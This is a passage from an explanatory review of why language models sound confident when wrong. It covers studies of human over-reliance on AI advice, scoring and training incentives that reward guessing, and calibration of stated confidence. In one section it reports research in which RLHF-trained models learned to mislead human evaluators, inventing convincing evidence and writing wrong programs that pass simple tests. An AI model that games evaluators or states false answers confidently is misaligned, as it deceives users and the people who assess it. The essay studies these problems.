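|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, whether participants asked for the advice or simply saw it. People with the advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

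Experiment 2 also asked participants how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, since even without AI, fewer people in this experiment declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues left the question out of experiment 3 and found a larger drop in "I don't know" answers.

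Payment made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, where a reminder of the stakes appeared with every question, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and more of their answers were right. Still, the payment rule implies that people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions and people without it lost about 3 cents, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question. The sums were small, and larger ones might have made people more cautious.

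Participants had little reason to suspect that the assistant would be so bad at these questions. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone who gives an AI's answer to a film question a 76% chance of being right might be drawing on fair experience of film questions in general, but participants didn't notice that these questions were unusual. People with research questions also need to notice when a question is unusual, because a model that is reliable on textbook material may be much less reliable on an obscure point.

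Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. If they do, the change will matter less, because most of the answers they adopt will be correct.

### Opinions of chatbots and actual use

Studies differ on whether people find AI more credible than humans. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,059 participants rated a scientist as more trustworthy than a chatbot. Dolan's *People trust human nurses more than AI* (2026) reports that people found health advice from nurses more credible than advice from AI, although the nature of the advice often mattered more than its source. By contrast, Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) describes a study by the University of Waterloo and University College London in which people rated identical content as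 more credible when it came from an AI system.

People may trust experts more than chatbots and still rely heavily on chatbots. Someone who trusts a nurse more may still act on a chatbot's answer because no nurse is available. Participants in the film experiments had to choose between the AI's answer and their own uncertain memory, not between an AI and a film scholar.

Researchers also need to distinguish what people think of an answer from what they do with it. In a review summarised in The Legal 500's *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (2026), Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin separate scepticism (recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking), verification (consulting other sources) and reliance (using the response in a decision). They say existing research often conflates the three. Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, measured reliance but did not record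 whether participants looked anything up, so their results cannot show how people who rejected the AI's answer found a better one.

Observations suggest that chatbot users verify little. In a study described in Technion's *Who says that's true?*, everyone conversed with a bot, but almost no one challenged it, asked it for evidence or asked why it had chosen its sources. Many were satisfied with a familiar website name or a feeling that the bot probably knew what it was doing. Lack of time doesn't explain this very well, because asking a follow-up question takes seconds. But such a question is only a weak check, since the reply comes from the same model.

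An older study from Purdue University looked at ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports that 52% of the answers contained misinformation, but people were inclined to trust them because they were polite and well written. Developers have long since replaced the model, so its error rate is only of historical interest, but the reason people gave for trusting it is still relevant because newer models are at least as polite and write at least as well.

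### How often would readers be misled?

The experiments mostly measure what people do when an answer is wrong. How often they are misled also depends on how often the model is wrong:

share of answers that mislead = share that are wrong × share of wrong answers that readers accept

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, about half of the assistant's advice was wrong. Participants accepted about 80% of the wrong advice they read, so it misled them on roughly 40% of the puzzles where they consulted the assistant. If only 5% of the advice had been wrong and people had accepted wrong advice at the same rate, it would have misled them on 4%. More accurate models may make people less careful, but even if readers accepted every wrong answer, a model that erred 5% of the time could mislead them on only 5% of questions.

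Newer models are therefore likely to mislead people less often on the kinds of questions most of these studies used, which were mainly exam questions, puzzles and trivia. The improvement may be smaller on harder questions. The acceptance rates come from lay people reading short answers, and may be different for a ten-page argument. A careful reader has more chances to find a mistake in a long argument, but checking it takes much longer, and the results on explanation length suggest that many readers would find it more convincing.

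### Would experts do better?

None of these experiments recruited specialists in the subject of the questions, so they provide little direct evidence about experts. Experts can check an answer against facts and methods they learned elsewhere, regardless of how well it is written. This may be why irrelevant remarks about the brain did not impress the neuroscience experts in Weisberg and colleagues' study. Experts should also gain more from honest hedging than the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation did, because they are more likely to know the right answer when a model's answer looks doubtful.

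General ability seems to give some protection against over-trust. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) were less likely to follow wrong advice. But in the second, the scores did not predict how often people followed the assistant, counting right and wrong advice together. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it.

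Experts may also lose some of their advantage if they rely on AI for long enough. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI system's recommendations became worse at diagnosis without it. That research involved medical images rather than written arguments, but it suggests that experts can lose the knowledge they need to check answers if they stop using it.

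Feeling knowledgeable about a subject does not seem to help people judge a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on questions in each subject, then compared those who expected to get more than half right with those who expected less. With GPT-3.5's answers, the discrimination scores were 0.60 for the first group and 0.58 for the second, with no good evidence of a difference, and their calibration errors were almost identical. There was no effect with PaLM 2 either. The participants were lay people rating themselves, and a tested specialist would probably do better. But a researcher who asks a model about a neighbouring field may overestimate their knowledge of it, and could be about as easy to mislead as these participants.

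## Why do models sound sure when they are wrong?

Models get their confident wording mostly from training. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate text whose writers usually knew the facts they stated. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" when it lacks the facts. But developers often score answers in a way that rewards guessing over saying so, and the people who rate answers tend to prefer assertive ones.

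### Style is easier to learn than facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all in the requested format and all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Grammar, spelling and polite phrasing follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well. The way experts write presumably recurs often enough for a model to learn it too. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from others. A model can therefore learn how biographies sound without learning most of the dates in them.

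Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks, writing a valid response and judging whether a given response is valid. They imagine a test in which half the responses are valid and half are random plausible errors. The language model can take this test if one counts a response as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem is

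error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability the model gives to the responses it classifies as valid and the probability of those responses in the training text. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could predict its training text better by scaling its probabilities for those responses up or down.

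A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 possible errors, so the ratio of valid responses to errors is about 0.005. If δ is zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the test must be wrong at least 19% of the time when it writes its own answers.

For facts without a pattern, a model's error rate depends on how many appear exactly once in the training text. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations in a sample that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model will never have seen about 20% of the birthdays that come up later. If it declines to answer only as often as people do in its training text, it will get nearly all of these wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

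The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so cleaner data would not solve the problem. Adding many examples of "I don't know" would not solve it either, probably because people write "I don't know" about gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the gaps in a model's.

Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and papers, although real references tend to appear in many places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

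Letter-counting errors have a similar explanation. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because the model receives text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

*Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and notes that the earlier version has no independent notion of truth. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The later papers avoid this problem by letting "error" mean a falsehood. But their result about rare facts still concerns facts that nobody could derive from other facts. Mathematicians can derive theorems, so the result implies little about how often models will be wrong in mathematics.

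The theory applies to models that remain calibrated, as measured by δ, which pretrained models tend to do, so it does not make hallucination inevitable in finished products. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that some questions will always be unanswerable, but argues that a model can decline to answer them.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A wrong answer scores the same as declining to answer, so a model scores higher on average by guessing, however small its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

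The exception, WildBench, may also favour guessing. It uses language models to grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A grader could reasonably score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, so a habit of guessing can spread even if nobody intends it. Training can also reward guessing directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses GRPO, a training method that has a model attempt each problem several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose that out of eight attempts at a problem, one is a lucky guess, four are wrong and three say "I don't know". If only right answers earn a point, training reinforces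 the lucky guess and discourages the other seven attempts equally.

### Making wrong answers cost something

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

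Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So a model should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 60%, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should decline. The table gives the expected score for answering under four penalties.

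| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point (t = 0.5) | 3 points (t = 0.75) | 9 points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school examinations have penalized wrong answers for years. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model may score below one that answers more readily only because its threshold for answering suits a different penalty. They also want existing, popular tests to adopt the rule, because a separate test of hallucination is easy to ignore.

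The 2026 paper tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its first test left out the scoring rule and tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The percentages below are calculated from rounded average scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
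|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and a third of those made by Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less surprising because the researchers used a different check there, which picked the better of the two answers and never declined.

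Stating the scoring rule also separated knowledge from willingness to guess. When the question made clear that declining would earn nothing, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while GPT-5's rose only from 49% to 50%. Ordinary accuracy scores would have greatly exaggerated the difference in what the two models knew.

### Objections and adoption

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold in tests and still guess in ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined is also crude, since a useful answer might offer a best guess and explain why it is doubtful. This limitation is serious for research questions, where a long answer can contain dozens of claims of varying reliability.

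Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object to judging hallucination mainly by easily checked accuracy, because fluent and persuasive text can distort a subject in ways these checks miss. The proposed penalty would not discourage a literature review that describes every paper correctly but misleads by leaving out those with opposing conclusions.

Few tests seem to have adopted the proposal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September 2026, lists MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K as well-known benchmarks that still give no credit for declining to answer. All four date from 2021 or earlier, so they probably have less influence on new models than the paper suggests.

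Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) cites the guessing argument and reports both how often a model answers and how often those answers are wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with prompts that stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which went as high as 100 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.

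Developers could also change the training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training. Moderate credit substantially reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Too much credit would presumably teach a model to decline questions it could have answered.

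### How raters' tastes enter the reward

Many questions have no answer that a program can check, so developers also train on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. They then adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A common formula for the reward model is

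probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters notice tone more reliably than errors, they can give an assertive wrong answer a higher score than a cautious right one. Training on those scores will then make assertive answers more likely.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects raters in this way. One group of online workers rated the overall quality of model outputs, such as summaries and product descriptions, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

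The researchers then instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. For each type of error, they checked a sample of 300 examples more carefully than the workers had and compared the two sets of error marks. The workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Rated assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Better answers may deserve a more assertive tone, which could explain some of that correlation but not why workers overlooked errors.

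The evidence that training on preference data makes models more assertive was tentative. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of this data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues did not compare Llama 2 before and after its preference training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained the models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, while the model argued for one of them. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether the code was correct and could run their own tests.

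The researchers used two reward models for the passages. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
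| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the models had barely become more accurate. With the first reward model, the evaluators judged outputs less accurately than chance. They still used the full three minutes on each passage and spent slightly longer on each program, so they had not become lazier.

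After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to catch. The arguments, which had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, became more consistent and used more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

The programming result is less worrying than it looks, because the training reward depended only on whether a program passed its two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate how people check code, but it would obviously be a poor one for a real product. The passage result with Arena votes is stronger evidence, because developers do train on general preferences like these. However, the models had about 7 billion parameters and were weak by current standards.

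When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators much less often. Much recent post-training rewards solutions that can be checked, which should reduce this problem in mathematics and programming. It may persist in questions about law, history or the interpretation of evidence, where developers still rely on someone's judgment. Rewarding correctness also still encourages guessing unless models get some credit for declining to answer.

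### Style in rankings and automated judges

Chatbot Arena also uses its votes to rank models, and companies cite the rankings in their advertising. Wen and colleagues note that such votes often come from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on a comparison. A model can therefore rise in the rankings by writing answers that look better at a glance.

In 2024 the site's operators introduced style control, which adjusts the ranking for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. It adds style to the formula for preferences:

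log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + w × (style of A − style of B)

The votes determine both the strengths and the weight w. In an invented example, model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a log-odds of 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of this, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to winning about 53% of votes, so most of A's apparent advantage came from length.

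The adjustment can go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information. It also covers only features that a program can count, such as length and formatting, and these may be the same in an assertive false statement and a cautious true one.

Many tests replace human raters with a language model, which is cheaper and faster. Kalai and colleagues report that these judges have sometimes marked long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics. The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments also trusted longer explanations more, so replacing people with a model does not necessarily remove their biases. A judge that has had preference training could have learned some of the same biases. If developers select models by such a judge's scores, they can end up favoring longer answers even on a test that is supposed to measure only correctness.

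### Has confident error declined?

Some newer models decline to answer much more often. On SimpleQA without a stated rule, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 76.8% of questions wrongly and declined 2.6%, while the later GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% wrongly and declined 63.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower, at 16.0% compared with 20.6%, but it was slightly higher than o4-mini's when Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess. The models therefore differed mainly in when they answered, not in how many questions they could answer correctly. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so developers can evidently resist the incentive to build models that guess.

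Progress has been uneven, though. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached a record 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis. It also reports a hallucination rate of nearly 90%, which must refer to the 43% of questions the model didn't get right. On those questions, GPT-5.5 usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

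The same measure can be calculated for SimpleQA. Of the questions it did not get right, o4-mini answered 97% wrongly and declined the rest. The share answered wrongly was more than 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, about 86% for GPT-5, about 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5-mini.

Yet when Gemini 3 Pro gave an answer on this test, it was right 72% of the time, compared with about 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 43% for GPT-5-mini. It guessed more often but also answered more questions correctly. How often a model says "I don't know" is therefore a poor guide to how far a reader can trust its answers, unless the reader also knows how often those answers are right.

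Models also still answer too often when wrong answers carry a large penalty. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 points per wrong answer, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

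## Does a model's stated confidence track its accuracy?

To decline the right questions, a model has to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If it could do this well, a reader could ask how sure it is and act on the reply. In most tests, a model's stated confidence carries some information about its accuracy. But models overstate their confidence most on the questions that are hardest for them, so it is less reliable for research questions, which tend to be hard.

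### Where a confidence figure comes from

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its tokens, such as the letter it chooses on a multiple-choice question. The probability of an answer's wording is a poor measure for longer answers, because the model divides probability among the many ways to word the same claim. Asking the model whether its answer is true avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports encouraging results for this method. It also reports that larger models are well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format.

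Token probabilities are less useful for models that reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning contains "so the answer must be C", the model is almost certain to answer "C", however poor the reasoning was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the probability of a reasoning model's final answer as its confidence and found a calibration error of 36 percentage points.

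Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten give 1961 as someone's year of birth, the model's confidence in 1961 is 70%. Asking ten times takes ten times as much compute as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a confidence score of 100% for it.

Token probabilities and repeated samples both measure a model's internal confidence. Expressed confidence is much easier to get, since a reader only has to ask for a percentage or notice the hedges in an answer. But the model writes "90%" as it writes any other text, so the figure need not match its internal confidence. Models also tend to round. On one task in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), ordinary chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, and reasoning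 models did so in 61%. Even so, for the three models where the paper could compare stated percentages with token probabilities, the stated percentages were usually slightly better calibrated.

### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

The expected calibration error, which Steyvers and colleagues used to assess readers, applies to models in the same way. The Brier score looks at each answer separately instead of grouping answers by confidence:

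Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Discrimination has the same 0.5 baseline as before, and a pair of one right and one wrong answer counts as half when both have the same confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets 70 right. Its calibration error is 20 points. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (0.7 + 24.3) / 100 = 0.25. The table compares this model with three other hypothetical models that get the same 70 questions right.

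| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 answers | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all 100 answers | 0 points | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 points | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 99% on the same 60, 80% on the other 40 | 21 points | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The model that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers find the 30 wrong answers. The last model is badly overconfident and has a slightly worse Brier score, yet I expect most readers would find it more useful once they knew its record, because they could read its "80%" as about 40%. Readers who have seen a model answer enough similar questions can correct for exaggeration, but not for confidence that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

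### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 several sets of questions and asked them how likely their answers were to be right. They preregistered the study, recording their planned analyses in advance. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right, but results differed greatly between question sets. The figures below are averages over the 11 models, calculated from each model's results.

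| Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| Reading comprehension from the SAT | 82% | 94% | −12 points |

Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if nothing like vanity is involved.

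These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test, LifeEval, that varies only difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model predicts their age at death and states the chance that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual chance. The models' stated confidence averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the actual chance was about 10%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

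Reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of about 4 points, compared with 15 for the chat models. Some of them may have learned the life tables in training, since more than 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of using specific figures from them. Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers showed almost no such signs, yet its error was also only 4 points, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

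Models that state similar confidence can differ widely in accuracy. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on average and got 36% right, while o3 stated 82% and got 97% right. A reader who saw only the stated confidence could not tell that the puzzles were hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that three older models were less sensitive to difficulty than people are. When told to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, the models gave stereotyped confidence estimates. Opening a prompt with "you are a leading mathematician" may therefore change a model's stated confidence for reasons unrelated to the question.

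*Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for 12 models on standard and hard tasks. On the standard tasks, the GPT model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 11 points, while the Claude model's fell 3 points short. On the hard tasks, the GPT model was overconfident by 37 points and the Claude model by 20, the smallest excess among the 12.

Research questions are usually closer to the hard tasks, so readers should expect a stated 90% to be too high. Subtracting a flat 20 or 30 points would be too much for the parts of a research problem that are routine for the model, and perhaps too little for the parts that nobody has solved. Working out the right correction requires a record of the model's answers to similar questions, which is rarely available for new research problems.

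### Results for newer models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert-written questions from dozens of academic subjects. Models give an answer and a confidence percentage for each. Scale AI's leaderboard for the test reports root-mean-square calibration error, which measures the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy and gives large gaps more weight. When the test first appeared, every model measured had a calibration error above 80% and an accuracy below 10%.

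By 18 February 2026 the errors were lower, according to Scale AI figures reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% |

Some of this improvement follows from higher accuracy alone. A model that always stated 95% confidence would have an error of 90 points if it got 5% of the questions right, and 49 points if it got 46% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is close to what such a model would have, so it may know more than its predecessors without being any better at recognising its mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro must have stated lower confidence on average, because always stating 95% would have given them errors above 60 points. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)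 argues that comparisons of models' calibration should take accuracy into account, since doing so can reverse the rankings.

The test probably also makes models look worse calibrated than they would on hard questions chosen some other way. Scale AI explains that a question could enter the test only if several leading models answered it wrongly, which favours questions where a model's confidence is misleading. Later models were not used in the selection, but they may make some of the same mistakes. The answer key has errors too. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, a finding that the test's developers partially replicated. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and so counts as overconfident.

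Question difficulty cannot explain differences in calibration between models of similar accuracy. On Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard, two models each got slightly more than a fifth of the questions right, but one had a calibration error of 34% and the other 72%.

Tests that penalise wrong answers instead measure confidence by whether a model chooses to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

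A model's net score can rise because it recalls more facts or because it gets better at declining questions it would answer wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong and 10% are partial or missing. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. If partial answers are excluded, about 93% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gives are right, compared with about 76% for Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon is evidently fairly good at answering only when it can recall the fact correctly. But recalling a fact is different from constructing an argument, and a model that can detect an unfamiliar name may fail to detect a gap in its own proof.

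### Predicting success on a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

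In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, any of which it could decline. An accepted contract paid the model $1 if it solved the task and charged it $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve, and they told the model the result of each contract it accepted. Because the reward and penalty were equal, a model should accept only if its chance of success is above 50%.

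The models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and became only slightly better at choosing ones they could complete.

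In the third experiment, models worked through 500 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after each step. Only four of the ten models predicted success significantly better after finishing than at the start, even though they had learned more about the task by then. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models had no advantage. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to rely much on a model's confidence in its finished work.

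It is also unclear whether these estimates reflect the model's own abilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) analysed yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 leading models on six benchmarks and found no evidence that they did. A model may instead be estimating how hard a question looks in general. Such an estimate would still help separate easy questions from hard ones, but would miss the model's own particular weaknesses.

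### Do hedges match internal confidence?

Readers see "probably" and "I think" more often than percentages. Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to test whether such hedges match a model's internal confidence. For each claim, they compared its decisiveness, which is how likely the wording makes the claim sound, with the model's confidence as measured by repeated sampling:

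faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If a model answers 1961 in seven of ten samples but writes "He was born in 1961" without a hedge, its decisiveness is 100%, its internal confidence is 70% and its faithfulness is 0.7. To compare models fairly, the researchers give each level of internal confidence equal weight when averaging the scores.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this measure and calls the match between stated and internal confidence weak. Even "weak" seems generous. A model that never hedged would score 0.5, because its internal confidence would average 50% across the levels. A model that added "maybe" to every answer would score 0.75 if readers took the word to mean 50%, even though its hedging would convey no information.

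*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated under default prompting, and that improvement depended on explicit prompting or further training. It also notes that people differ considerably in how they interpret the same hedge, so even a model that hedged consistently would mislead some readers.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method that aims to make a model's hedges match its internal confidence without changing what it asserts. The researchers sample several answers to each question, measure how much the answers agree, and insert a hedge that reflects the level of agreement. They then train the model on the edited answers. If the model repeats the same error in every sample, the training will teach it to state that error firmly.

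### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues tried to train for accuracy and calibration together. Their model reasons about a question, answers it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

A right answer earns 1 point, less a penalty for doubting it, and a wrong answer earns nothing, less a penalty for believing it. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

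p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

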